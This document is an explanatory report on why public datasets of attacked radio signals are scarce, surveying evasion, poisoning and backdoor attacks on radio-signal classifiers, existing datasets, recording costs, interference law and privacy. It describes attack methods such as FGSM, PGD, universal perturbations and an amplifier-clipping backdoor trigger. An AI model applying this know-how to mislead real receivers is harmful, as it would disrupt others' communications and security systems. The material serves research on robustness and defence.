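# The shortage of public datasets for evaluating adversarial machine learning in wireless security research

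## What does it mean to attack machine learning in a radio receiver?

Radio-frequency machine learning (RFML) is machine learning applied to received radio signals, usually with little hand-designed processing before the model. Engineers use it to identify the type of a signal, identify the device that sent it and detect people moving nearby. As with image classifiers, a small, deliberately crafted change to the input can make these models give a wrong answer. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and defences against them.

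Few public datasets contain attacked radio signals, so most groups that study these attacks compute their own, either on collections of clean signals or on data they made and did not release. This makes it hard to tell whether one group's attack is stronger than another's, or whether one defence is better. What happens to a signal on its way to the model explains both why a shared dataset would help and why it is awkward to make.

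### From transmitter to classifier

A radio transmitter sends data by varying a carrier, a sine wave at a chosen frequency. The modulation scheme is the rule that turns bits into changes in the wave. QPSK moves the wave between four phases, and 16-QAM uses sixteen combinations of phase and amplitude. The transmitter's hardware slightly distorts the signal. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, 2026) models the power amplifier as a clipper, which passes weak samples unchanged and cuts strong ones to a fixed threshold.

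Next comes the channel: everything that changes a signal between transmitter and receiver, such as loss, delay, reflections and movement. Radio waves bounce, so a receiver picks up several copies of the same signal. PySDR's *Multipath Fading*, a chapter of an online textbook on software-defined radio, describes how each copy arrives with its own delay and attenuation and how the copies add up at the antenna. In simplified form, the received samples are

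$$x[n] = \sum_{l} h[l]\, s[n-l] + w[n],$$

where $s$ is the transmitted signal, $h[l]$ gives the strength and phase of the copy that arrives $l$ samples late, and $w$ is noise.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the signal's power divided by the noise power, usually expressed in decibels as $10\log_{10}(P_{\text{signal}}/P_{\text{noise}})$. A signal with 100 times the power of the noise has an SNR of 20 dB. At 0 dB the two are equally strong, and at negative values the noise is stronger. Detection at negative SNR is "usually pretty tough", according to PySDR's *Noise and Random Variables*.

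The receiver turns this wave into numbers. It multiplies the incoming signal separately by a cosine at the carrier frequency and by a copy of that cosine shifted by 90 degrees. This removes the carrier and leaves two slowly varying voltages, which two converters measure at regular intervals. Each pair of measurements is an I/Q sample (in-phase and quadrature). Software stores the pair as one complex number, $I + jQ$, whose length gives the wave's amplitude and whose angle gives its phase. In an example from PySDR's *IQ Sampling*, a receiver with a sample rate of 2 MHz delivers two million pairs a second. The receiver also alters the samples, for example by introducing small errors in frequency and timing.

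A classifier takes a short block of these samples. In RML2016.10a, a public collection of simulated signals that many studies use, a block holds 128 I/Q samples, or 256 numbers. The classifier returns a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

In older systems, an expert chose statistical features that separate the classes, software computed them, and a fairly simple algorithm used them to classify signals. In *The RFML Ecosystem*, Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020) reserve the term RFML for deep learning that reduces the need for such features, which mostly means neural networks that work on raw radio data. But according to *An Analysis of RF Transfer Learning Behavior Using Synthetic Data* (2022), the literature often applies the term to any machine learning on radio signals.

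### Three tasks

Modulation classification means identifying from a received signal which modulation scheme the transmitter used. A radio that shares spectrum can use the scheme to help identify its neighbours, and an eavesdropper needs to know it before trying to recover the message. Wong and colleagues call modulation classification perhaps the most researched application of radio frequency machine learning (RFML).

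RF fingerprinting, also called specific emitter identification, determines which individual device sent a signal. Even transmitters from the same production line differ, because their oscillators, mixers and amplifiers deviate slightly from specification. These deviations shape the waveform without disturbing communication. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a system in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, using one software-defined receiver and ten commercial transmitters for LoRa, a radio protocol for low-power devices.

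Wi-Fi sensing works on the radio channel itself. A receiver has to estimate the channel to decode a packet, and it does so from pilot symbols, which are known patterns inside each packet. The estimate, called channel state information (CSI), contains one complex number for each pair of transmitting and receiving antennas on each subcarrier, a narrow slice of the Wi-Fi band. Someone walking through the room changes the signal's reflections and therefore the CSI. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, 2025) describes systems that sample CSI 1,000 to 10,000 times a second and feed the series to a model that identifies an activity or a person. IEEE 802.11bf, a recent amendment to the Wi-Fi standard, makes sensing a formal function of Wi-Fi.

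Signal features that one task depends on can be a nuisance in another. A fingerprinting model relies entirely on the quirks of the transmitter, which a modulation classifier should ignore. Both should ignore the effects of the channel, which a sensing model relies on. A set of recordings that suits one task, whether of ordinary signals or of attacks, may therefore be useless for another.

### Evasion

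An evasion attack alters the input of a model already trained. The attacker adds a perturbation, a crafted signal, to the legitimate one. In the illustration that Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, give, a QPSK signal with a small perturbation comes out of the classifier as 16-QAM. Written as a problem to solve, with $x$ for the input, $y$ for its true label and $f_k$ for the model's score for class $k$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

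$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \ne y.$$

The left-hand condition keeps the perturbation within a budget $\varepsilon$, and the right-hand one requires a wrong prediction. The subscript $p$ determines how the perturbation's size is measured. With $p=\infty$, the budget limits the largest change to any single number. With $p=2$, it limits the perturbation's total energy, a natural choice in radio, where the attacker's limited resource is power. Papers state the budget as a ratio of powers, though not always the same ratio. This version is untargeted because any wrong prediction counts. In a targeted attack, the model must output one particular wrong class. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.

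Exact solutions are hard to compute, so attackers approximate. The standard algorithms all came to radio from image recognition.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, with respect to each number in the input. It then moves every number by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss: $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Because the method uses only one step, it takes little computation but is rather coarse.

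Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind. Whenever the accumulated perturbation exceeds the budget, the algorithm moves it back to the nearest allowed point. PGD usually finds better perturbations than FGSM. When Ma and colleagues attacked one LoRa fingerprinting network, it misclassified 87.2% of packets under FGSM and 96.2% under PGD.

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single signal that causes errors on most inputs. An attacker can prepare it in advance, whereas FGSM and PGD require the specific input being attacked, which an over-the-air attacker rarely knows. Sadeghi and Larsson compute one by collecting the harmful directions for a sample of inputs and taking the direction these have most in common.

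Adversarial training, the best-known defence, uses the attacks as teaching material. During training an algorithm such as PGD keeps generating perturbed inputs, and the model learns to give them their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its report on the terminology of such attacks, lists the price: heavy computation, and usually some loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

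### Poisoning and backdoors

A poisoning attack alters the data on which a model trains, and the aim may be simply to make the model perform worse. In a backdoor attack, which some papers call a Trojan attack, the attacker adds a pattern called a trigger to some training examples and usually relabels them as a chosen target class. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input, and then it outputs the target class. NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

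Most backdoor studies on radio signals insert the trigger into the stored dataset. Salmi and Bogucka produce it before transmission. Their simulated attacker raises samples that lie just under the amplifier's clipping threshold to just over it, so that the amplifier creates the distortion that serves as the trigger. With 5% of the training signals poisoned this way, at an SNR of 8 dB, about 95% of triggered test signals were classified as the target class. Two earlier attacks that edit the dataset needed to poison 12% and 15% to do as well. The attacker must still alter the dataset, however, because the method also changes the labels of the poisoned signals, which a transmitter alone cannot do.

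### What the attacker knows

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it. White-box attacks test the worst case. To carry out a black-box attack, the attacker usually trains a surrogate model and computes the perturbation against it. The attacker then uses that perturbation on the real model, because perturbations that fool one network often fool another trained for the same task.

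In image recognition, a black-box attacker can often query the target system and study its answers. Adesina and colleagues point out that a wireless attacker generally cannot. The attacker must instead observe how the radios behave and train a surrogate model on data collected through a channel that differs from the victim's. Attacking a fingerprinting system is harder still, because the attacker may be unable to record enough signals from the victim's devices. Ma and colleagues therefore also used surrogate devices, which are other transmitters that use the same protocol. With these devices, a surrogate model and a universal perturbation, they caused 81.7% of packets to be misclassified, although they added the perturbation in software.

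Researchers define "black-box" differently, so two black-box success rates may come from attackers with very different advantages. Sadeghi and Larsson call their surrogate attack black-box. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, accept the name but note that the attack assumes knowledge of the entire training dataset. Ma and colleagues would class an attacker with that knowledge as grey-box, and keep "black-box" for one who has neither the data nor the model.

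### Where the perturbation enters

An image attacker typically edits the file that the classifier will read, but a radio attacker can act in at least three places. Flowers and colleagues built their threat model around these places.

With direct access, the attacker adds the perturbation in software at the classifier's input, so the model receives exactly $x+\delta$. This setup is convenient for research and useful as a worst case, but a real attacker would first have to break into the receiver's signal processing.

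The sender can also add the perturbation at the transmitter. In this case the sender is the "attacker" and wants a friendly receiver to read the message but an eavesdropper's classifier to misclassify the signal. The eavesdropper receives $h*(s+\delta)+w$, where $*$ is the sum over delayed copies given earlier. The signal and perturbation stay aligned in time, but both pass through the channel and the receiver's hardware, and the friendly receiver has to recover the message despite the perturbation.

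Finally, a separate radio can transmit it. The victim then receives

$$x = h_{\text{sender}} * s \;+\; h_{\text{attacker}} * \delta \;+\; w,$$

with a different channel for each transmitter. The attacker's channel weakens the perturbation and can turn it in a direction that no longer harms the classifier. Timing is a problem too, since the two radios do not share a clock. A perturbation that works only when it lines up with the signal sample by sample is of little use here, which is why Sadeghi and Larsson made a point of showing that their universal perturbations keep their effect when shifted in time. The receiver may also filter out part of the perturbation, or round it off when it converts voltages to numbers. For CSI the path is more indirect still: the model's input is an estimate that the receiver computes from packets, and the attacker has to disturb the packets so that the estimate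 goes wrong in the right way.

Jamming also sends unwanted energy at a receiver, but it relies on power, adding enough noise that the receiver can no longer make out the signal. The effect of an adversarial perturbation depends on its shape. Flowers and colleagues compared the two at the input of a classifier that distinguishes 11 modulation schemes. An FGSM perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power drove accuracy below random guessing. Gaussian noise needed 8 dB more power, about six times as much, to lower accuracy that far.

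The victim may also be less likely to notice an adversarial perturbation than jamming, which has to corrupt the message to succeed. In a simulation by the same group with the perturbation added at the transmitter, the model's accuracy on BPSK, a simple two-phase scheme, fell to about zero with no visible rise in bit errors at the friendly receiver. That held only at SNRs above 15 dB, and the perturbation was fairly strong, at roughly 40% of the signal's power.

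### What a benchmark dataset is for

A benchmark dataset gives every research group the same inputs, labels and split between training and test examples, so the data cannot explain differences in the accuracies they report. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) also calls for shared code, so that others can compare their own solutions with published ones.

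Using the same dataset is not quite enough to make two papers' results comparable. Sadeghi and Larsson trained on half of RML2016.10a's 220,000 examples and tested on the other half, while Flowers and colleagues held back a random 30% for testing. That difference is probably minor, and a published split would remove it. The difference in attacks matters more. RML2016.10a contains no attacked signals, so each group computed perturbations against a network it had trained itself, and the two papers measured accuracy on different perturbed inputs.

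## How scarce are public datasets, and which of them contain attacks?

Public collections of radio signals exist for modulation classification, RF fingerprinting and Wi-Fi sensing, and several useful ones have appeared since 2025. Almost all of them contain only ordinary signals. The clearest exception is the dataset released with *Waveform Manipulation Against DNN-based Modulation Classification Attacks* (Varkatzas and Argyriou, 2023), which contains signals altered to mislead a modulation classifier, although the alterations are not perturbations computed against a model.

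### Requests for data

In 2020, Sagduyu and colleagues wrote that there were too few real wireless datasets for the situations security researchers need to study, such as a band in which an intelligent jammer is active. They did not think simulation could fill the gap, because it is hard to model every effect of the channel and the radio hardware reliably. They also warned that researchers would pick problems to suit the available data, and thought this was already happening. Many groups, they noted, worked on modulation recognition, while other kinds of signal classification lagged behind. They proposed a public database for wireless security modelled on the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of known software flaws.

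Adesina and colleagues made a similar complaint in their review of attacks on wireless models. They found only "a handful" of public datasets for machine learning in wireless, cited six, and noted that such datasets typically contain no recorded attacks. They wanted new datasets that vary the channel, interference and waveform and include attacks on models. They also urged researchers to run attacks and defences on actual radios. Yalin Sagduyu co-wrote both papers, so the two complaints are not independent.

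Surveys from 2026 still call for public data. *Foundation Models for Wireless Communications* (2026), which covers large pre-trained models for radio networks, describes existing datasets as "often proprietary or fragmented". It calls for shared benchmarks with fixed data splits, tasks and metrics, and with rules that keep test data separate from training data. It lists robustness among the things to measure and mentions one early attempt at such a benchmark, CFM-Bench. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) covers AI that detects and stops attacks on 6G-connected systems such as vehicles and power grids. It reviews 128 studies and includes data and evaluation among its five groups of open problems. Neither survey focuses on attacks against models that classify radio signals, so they are better evidence of a continuing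 shortage of wireless data than of a shortage of attacked signals.

### What the attack studies used

The tables in the review by Adesina and colleagues list the data behind each study, so they also show how much attack research relied on public data. The count below includes each paper once, even if it appears in two tables. A paper that combined a RadioML dataset with other data counts under RadioML, the family of modulation datasets that includes RML2016.10a. "Own data" means data that a group simulated or recorded itself.

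| Task of the attacked model | RadioML | Own data only | Other named dataset | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation classification | 13 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| All other tasks | 3 | 17 | 2 | 22 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 2 | 42 |

Of the 42 studies, 24 relied entirely on data the researchers had made themselves. Some of those researchers may have released their data, but the tables do not record whether they did. Sixteen studies used RadioML, 11 of them with no other data. The remaining two studies used a set of spectrum measurements from 5,282 locations and a dataset on power allocation in base stations with many antennas.

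These numbers fit the warning that available data influences what researchers study. Most groups used a standard dataset where one existed, while 17 of 22 studies in other areas made their own. Nearly half of all the studies attacked modulation classifiers, which Adesina and colleagues attribute largely to the availability of modulation datasets. The count can't prove this, because modulation classification is also easy to set up, and a group that had already chosen it would naturally use RadioML.

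Only one of the 42 studies lists RF fingerprinting as a task, and none lists sensing people through Wi-Fi. Researchers have since published attack studies on both, including those by Ma and colleagues and by Gopalakrishnan and Hailes. The count covers the field up to about 2021, and the proportions have probably changed.

### Public collections of ordinary signals

RadioML is still the usual dataset for modulation classification. Its distributor, DeepSig, says the 2018 edition contains both over-the-air recordings and signals with simulated channel effects, across 24 modulation types. HisarMod2019.1 is entirely simulated and covers 26 types.

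Recorded signals have become easier to find. *DeepRFSoC* contains eight modulation schemes that passed through the converters of a real radio chip, with fading, timing offsets and Doppler shifts. The *Real-World IQ Dataset for Automatic Radio Modulation Recognition under Multipath Channels* (2026) has seven signal types recorded at 2.4 GHz, with and without multipath. Its SNRs range only from 20 to 30 dB, so it can't be used to study attacks on noisy signals.

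Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) present the most ambitious of the recorded modulation datasets in *Adversarial Robust ViT-based Automatic Modulation Recognition in Practical Deep Learning-based Wireless Systems*. They considered RadioML too unrealistic for testing attacks and defences, so they made their own recordings. They transmitted 21 types of signal at four power levels and recorded them 5, 10 and 15 metres away, outdoors, in a hallway with a clear line of sight, and in a room without one.

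Newer datasets still reuse RadioML's classes. The eight classes in *DeepRFSoC* are the eight digital schemes in RML2016.10a. Li and colleagues included all eleven RML2016.10a classes and added Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ZigBee signals. This reuse makes results easier to compare, but it also means that classes chosen in 2016 still influence what researchers test.

For RF fingerprinting, the number of recordings matters less than the variety of transmitters, receivers and days. A network trained on one afternoon's recordings may learn to identify devices by their positions in the room instead of by their hardware. In *SMoRFFI*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) say that earlier public datasets contain few devices, and that these are of different models. Devices of different models are easier to tell apart than devices of the same model.

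Guo and colleagues recorded 123 units of the same small Wi-Fi device, and a random forest, a fairly simple classifier, identified the right unit 89.06% of the time. They released the data and the code for every step from recording to evaluation. But every transmitter sat 50 cm from the same receiver in one office, and the raw recordings contain only the preamble, the known pattern that opens each Wi-Fi frame. Another researcher could use the data to compute perturbations for these preambles, but not to test whether they would still work with a different receiver or across a larger room.

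WiSig, another Wi-Fi collection, does not share SMoRFFI's weaknesses. It contains packets from 174 transmitters, recorded by 41 receivers on four days within a month. A public LoRa collection from Oregon State University covers 25 transmitters, recorded on different days, in different places and with different receivers. For Wi-Fi sensing, CSI-Bench has 461 hours of data on 35 people in 26 indoor environments, with labels for tasks such as detecting falls and monitoring breathing.

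| Collection | Task | Size | Origin | Devices, receivers and days | Attacks on models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RML2016.10a | Modulation | 220,000 blocks, 11 classes | Simulated | Not applicable | None |
| RadioML 2018.01A | Modulation | 2.56 million blocks, 24 classes | Simulated and recorded | Not specified | None |
| HisarMod2019.1 | Modulation | 780,000 blocks, 26 classes | Simulated | Not applicable | None |
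| *DeepRFSoC* | Modulation | 8 classes | Recorded on a radio chip | One hardware platform | None described |
| *Real-World IQ Dataset for Automatic Radio Modulation Recognition under Multipath Channels* | Modulation | 7 classes | Recorded | Not specified | None described |
| Li and colleagues | Modulation | Over 30 million samples, 21 classes | Recorded | Two kinds of transmitter, three settings | None listed |
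| Varkatzas and Argyriou | Modulation | 210,000 blocks, 10 classes | Simulated | Not applicable | One type of fixed waveform |
| SMoRFFI | Fingerprinting | 123,000 preambles | Recorded | 123 transmitters, 1 receiver, days not specified | None described |
| WiSig | Fingerprinting | 10 million packets | Recorded | 174 transmitters, 41 receivers, 4 days | None |
| Oregon State LoRa set | Fingerprinting | Several indoor and outdoor set-ups | Recorded | 25 transmitters, several receivers and days | None |
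| CSI-Bench | Wi-Fi sensing | 461 hours | Recorded | 35 people, 26 environments | None |

The table gives dataset sizes in different units, so comparing the figures directly can mislead. Guo and colleagues' dataset has 35.42 million I/Q samples, in 123,000 preambles of 288 samples each. RML2016.10a has about 28 million samples, in 220,000 blocks, and the 2018 edition of RadioML has about 2.6 billion.

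The variety of a dataset can also affect results more than its size. When Li and colleagues trained their classifier on half of the data, its accuracy was similar to that with all of it, and above 80% in every setting. When they tested it in a location missing from the training data, accuracy averaged about 58% with similar transmit power and distance, and about 55% when those changed too, even though nobody had attacked the signals. An attack study that moves to a new location therefore needs clean recordings from there too. Otherwise, researchers will attribute errors caused by the move to the attack.

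### The Thessaly dataset

Varkatzas and Argyriou wanted to hide a signal's modulation from an eavesdropper while letting the intended receiver decode it as usual. Their transmitter multiplies the signal by a second waveform,

$$x_{\text{sp}}(t) = \cos\varphi(t) + j\sin\varphi(t), \qquad \varphi(t) = \beta\,\sin(2\pi f_m t), \qquad \beta = \delta f/f_m,$$

whose amplitude is always one and whose phase $\varphi$ swings back and forth. The parameter $\delta f$ sets how far the signal's frequency strays, and $f_m$ sets how often it swings. Since only the phase changes, the transmitted power stays the same. The intended receiver gets both parameters in encrypted form, rebuilds the waveform and cancels it without any loss of SNR.

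In their simulations with single-carrier signals, the eavesdropper's neural network fell below 10% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes, when $\delta f$ was larger than $f_m$. When $\delta f$ was smaller, accuracy reached about 38%. The network misclassified almost every scheme as PAM4, which uses four amplitude levels, but still classified two of the analogue schemes correctly. Training it on disguised signals helped little. Accuracy never exceeded 11% at any SNR tested with $\delta f = 75$ Hz and $f_m = 25$ Hz, and it reached 44% with $\delta f = 24$ Hz and $f_m = 77$ Hz. Classification was good again once the intended receiver had removed the waveform, which suggests that the waveform caused the errors.

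The dataset contains about 1.25 GB of signals simulated in MATLAB. One part has 160,000 blocks in ten single-carrier modulation schemes, the same classes as RML2016.10a except for one. The other part has 50,000 blocks in five schemes sent with OFDM, the method Wi-Fi uses to spread data over many narrow subcarriers. Each block has 1,024 samples, and SNRs range from -10 to 30 dB. The simulation includes noise and, for some experiments, multipath fading, but leaves out hardware imperfections.

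This dataset is useful for Varkatzas and Argyriou's stated purpose of testing whether new classifiers can identify signals despite the disguise. It is much less useful for testing robustness to evasion attacks in general. They write down the usual optimisation problem for such an attack, but instead of solving it they choose a fixed waveform, without using any classifier's gradients. A model could therefore do well on this dataset and still fail against a weak perturbation computed specifically for that model.

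Nor is the perturbation small. Varkatzas and Argyriou don't mind if the eavesdropper notices it, so they set no limit on its size beyond keeping the total transmitted power constant. If $x$ is the original signal, the disguise amounts to adding $(x_{\text{sp}}-1)\,x$. Averaged over a full swing, the power of this added signal is

$$2 - 2J_0(\delta f/f_m)$$

times that of the original, where $J_0$ is a Bessel function. For $\delta f = 75$ Hz and $f_m = 25$ Hz, that is about 2.5 times the signal's power. The FGSM perturbation with which Flowers and colleagues drove a classifier below random guessing had a tenth of the signal's power.

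The published parameters also imply that each block should be almost undistorted, apart from a nearly constant rotation. At the stated sample rate of 40 MHz, a block of 1,024 samples lasts about 26 microseconds. Varkatzas and Argyriou keep $\delta f$ to at most 100 Hz, which turns the phase by less than one degree in that time. Either such rotations are enough to cause errors in the network, or the frequencies in the files are on a different scale from those in the paper. Results from the dataset will be hard to interpret until this is settled.

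IEEE DataPort, an online repository for engineering data, has two records of the set: *A Dataset with Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Wireless Modulation Classification* (Argyriou, 2023) and *Dataset with Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning for Modulation Classification* (Argyriou and Varkatzas, 2023). Their descriptions are nearly identical, but their identifiers differ. They are probably the same data, so an inventory should count them only once. The titles can also confuse readers of the paper, because the records describe the waveform as the attack, while the paper treats the eavesdropper's classifier as the attack and the waveform as the defence.

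### Attack recordings that may exist elsewhere

Li and colleagues came closer to recording a conventional evasion attack. They computed perturbations against their own trained classifier and transmitted them from a separate radio to attack signals of different modulation types. They tested the classifier on the received signals in all three settings. They called the result "a new dataset".

Li and colleagues offer their datasets and code for download, but it is unclear whether the download includes attacked signals. Their table of the collection's contents lists settings, transmit powers, distances, modulation schemes and similar parameters, but has no entry for attacked signals. If the download does include them, it is the closest yet to what Adesina and colleagues asked for.

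Gopalakrishnan and Hailes released software for testing Wi-Fi sensing models, and others can add CSI datasets, networks and defences to it. The software computes its attacks on stored, preprocessed CSI, so it does not supply recordings of attacks transmitted over the air. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes consider a comparison with real wireless attack data an important next step, and cite two earlier studies as examples of such data. Some laboratories have evidently made such recordings, though they may not have published them.

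Researchers studying poisoning and backdoor attacks have mostly altered existing datasets. In one backdoor study covered in the review by Adesina and colleagues, for example, the trigger was a phase shift applied to some of the signals in RML2016.10a. None of the collections in the table includes a poisoned training set of this kind.

Other attack data may be in repositories under titles that don't mention attacks, or in the code released with individual papers. A central database like the one Sagduyu and colleagues proposed would make such data much easier to find.

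### Intrusion and jamming datasets

Many public datasets record attacks on wireless networks, but few of those attacks target machine learning models. 5G-NIDD contains traffic from a 5G test network in Finland, including denial-of-service floods, which overwhelm a service with requests, and port scans, which probe a machine for ways in. NetsLab-5GORAN-IDD is an intrusion dataset for 5G networks built on Open RAN, an architecture that lets operators combine equipment from different vendors. Hussain and colleagues compare methods for detecting anomalies and denial-of-service attacks across twelve datasets.

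In an intrusion dataset, traffic is labeled "benign" or with the name of an attack, and the model has to detect the attacks. The attacker would do the same thing if no machine learning were involved. In a dataset of evasion attacks, each signal would be labeled with its true class, such as QPSK, and the attacker's only aim would be to make the model predict a different one. The inputs differ too, since intrusion detectors typically work on records of network traffic, not I/Q samples. A researcher could train a detector on 5G-NIDD and then craft traffic to evade it, but that would test a model of network traffic and would not show how vulnerable a modulation classifier is.

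Jamming datasets are closer to the subject because they record radio energy. *WiFiSpectralJam* (2026) is a large open collection of Wi-Fi spectral scans made under controlled jamming, and it cites earlier jamming datasets. A spectral scan measures the power at each frequency and discards the phase, so a classifier that needs I/Q samples cannot use it.

I/Q recordings of jamming would at least work as input to such a classifier. They could provide a baseline by showing how much accuracy a model loses from interference alone. But they could not replace an evasion attack, because a model that copes well with recorded jamming may still fail against a much weaker signal designed to mislead it.

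## Why are so few datasets made and released?

The best-documented reason for the shortage is that recording radio signals takes a lot of time and equipment. This helps explain why over-the-air recordings of attacks are rare, but not why so few groups release the attacks they have already computed in software, which take up little space. Privacy and secrecy mainly restrict recordings of other people's signals, and the law against interference affects only attacks that someone transmits. Academic incentives and fear of misuse may also contribute, but there is little direct evidence for either.

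### The cost of recording

Vision and language researchers can gather training data from the web, but radio researchers have to record theirs, which takes specialised hardware and controlled surroundings (Zhang, Farzanullah and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Modal Data-Enhanced Foundation Models for Prediction and Control in Wireless Networks*).

Clark, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems*, estimate that collecting signals over the air takes "many orders of magnitude" more time and money than simulating them. Free software can simulate many signals in parallel, limited only by computing power, whereas a radio needs a second to produce a second of signal. Researchers also have to buy and configure the radios. Unless they are studying off-the-shelf devices, they still have to do most of the work of simulation, because they must generate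 the signals that the radios send. Recording in the field adds the cost of sturdy mobile equipment.

Clark and colleagues give no budget or hourly figures, so their estimate is a judgement, though one informed by experience of both methods. They spent four months in 2018 making recordings with two weatherproofed radios at a Virginia Tech farm, and then had to discard those with irregular values or very low SNR. They warn that collecting ten times as many examples can extend fieldwork from days to months.

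Almost all the effort behind one smaller dataset must have gone into setting up devices, moving them and waiting for them to age, because the recordings are so short. For *Bluetooth and WiFi Dataset for Real World RF Fingerprinting of Commercial Devices*, Jagannath, Kane and Jagannath (2023) recorded each of eight Raspberry Pi computers and two laptops sending Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, at six transmit powers or distances, in two periods several months apart. That makes 240 combinations. Each recording lasts 0.6 seconds (40 million samples at 66.67 million samples a second). If the group recorded each combination once, as the total size of 72 GB suggests, the whole dataset contains less than two and a half minutes of signal.

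Including attacks multiplies the number of recordings needed. To test three attack methods, each at five perturbation powers and from three positions, the same group would have needed 45 attacked recordings for every clean one, or 10,800 in all. An attack from a separate radio also requires two transmitters to run at once, and the researchers have to log the signals' relative timing and the strength of each at the receiver. Jagannath and colleagues avoided such problems by switching on one device at a time. Researchers at Northeastern University's Institute for the Wireless Internet of Things did the same for their Wi-Fi fingerprinting collection, *Datasets Release* (2020).

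Labelling takes a lot of work when the signals come from other people's devices. *Data Collection, Standardization, and Public Access* (Watson, 2026), a presentation on radio data projects at the US research organisation MITRE, identifies consistent labelling as the bottleneck and treats collecting petabytes of data as a solved problem. In a laboratory, the basic labels take almost no work because the researchers decide what each radio sends.

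Wong and colleagues also cite the staff time needed to collect and label recordings, and say that simulated data is the most common kind because public tools make it easy to generate and label. In their table of earlier work, 34 of the 46 studies listed under signal classification used only simulated data.

### Storage, and attacks that cost little to store

Raw recordings are large. A receiver that takes 25 million samples a second and stores each in four bytes produces 360 GB of data an hour. IEEE DataPort's *IQ samples* page lists a 5.7 TB Wi-Fi fingerprinting dataset, MobRFFI, recorded at that sampling rate on two days in 2024.

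Simulated data can be just as hard to distribute. In 2018 MITRE worked on a US Army contest whose simulated signals totalled 40 TiB, and Watson says distributing them was a harder problem than the machine learning. At 100 megabits a second, one copy would take about 41 days to download.

Researchers can shrink a dataset by keeping only the part of each signal they need. *WiSig* (2021) offers 1.4 TB of raw recordings and a 76.9 GB edition that contains only the preambles. The smaller edition is enough for many fingerprinting studies, but not for studies of attacks that target the rest of the packet.

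Many attacks would need far less space. RML2016.10a contains about 56 million numbers, so an attacked copy would take up 225 MB at four bytes per number. A hundred copies, covering ten attacks at ten strengths, would take up 22.5 GB, less than a third of the size of WiSig's smaller edition. The groups that published attacks on RML2016.10a had to compute the perturbed signals anyway.

Recording and storage therefore can't explain why these files are missing from public repositories. One likely reason is that each file contains attacks on one model, which makes it less useful for testing others. Another is that a group can release its code instead and let others compute the attacks.

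### The law on interference

Transmitting an attack can be illegal. Section 333 of Title 47 of the US Code forbids anyone to "willfully or maliciously interfere with or cause interference to" the radio communications of a licensed or authorised station, or of one that the US government operates (govinfo, *Willful or malicious interference*). Willful interference is illegal even without malice, and the section contains no exception for research.

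This ban clearly covers jamming someone else's network. It is less clear whether it covers an evasion attack, because the perturbation may mislead only the classifier and leave the message readable. But the perturbation is still an unwanted transmission, and it could disrupt a neighbour's communications if it is too strong or on the wrong frequency. Researchers therefore have to prevent interference with other people's radios even when they attack only their own.

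Researchers can test attacks without interfering with other radio users. The simplest way is to connect the radios by cable, so that very little of the signal escapes. They can also work in a shielded room or an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb radio waves. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission also grants experimental licences, on condition that the experiment does not cause harmful interference to authorised users.

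Researchers already make large recordings by such methods. *Datasets Release* covers transmissions from 20 software-defined radios, sent by cable and over the air in a laboratory, and from ten of the same radios in an anechoic chamber. *Spectro-Temporal RF Identification using Deep Learning* (2021) presents SPREAD, a dataset with about 800,000 labelled transmissions recorded using cables and shielding, and another 90,000 from an anechoic chamber. These datasets contain ordinary signals, but a group could record attacks with the same equipment. One group has already attacked a drone detector in a shielded room, and Li and colleagues transmitted their perturbations indoors and outdoors.

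Tests over a cable or in an anechoic chamber are less realistic than tests over the air. A cable removes the reflections and movement that affect an over-the-air attack, and an anechoic chamber removes most reflections. Researchers can add these effects in software, but then they depend on a simulation again.

Section 333 therefore rules out attacks on strangers' networks, but not attack recordings in general. It doesn't apply to clean recordings or to attacks that researchers add to stored samples. It may plausibly have discouraged some groups from recording attacks in realistic settings. Clark and colleagues mention electronic warfare as an example of something that many military projects cannot practically test live, but they don't say whether the obstacle is the law, the cost or secrecy.

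### Private messages in raw recordings

I/Q samples preserve whatever the receiver picked up, including the content of messages. NITRD's *Making Data Available for National Spectrum Management* (2025), which reports on a workshop US agencies held in 2023, explains that anyone with a stored recording can later run it through a software receiver and may recover audio, video or application data. The workshop's participants concluded that this makes I/Q data hard to store and share. Encryption protects the content of many modern signals, but an observer may still be able to see which devices were communicating and when.

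Several laws restrict the interception of communications. In the United States, Section 605 of Title 47 forbids people to intercept a radio communication without the sender's authorisation and divulge its contents or existence. Its exceptions include broadcasts to the general public. The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intentionally intercepting electronic communications unless they are readily accessible to the public. In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive requires member states to prohibit intercepting or storing other people's communications without the users' consent, unless the law authorises it.

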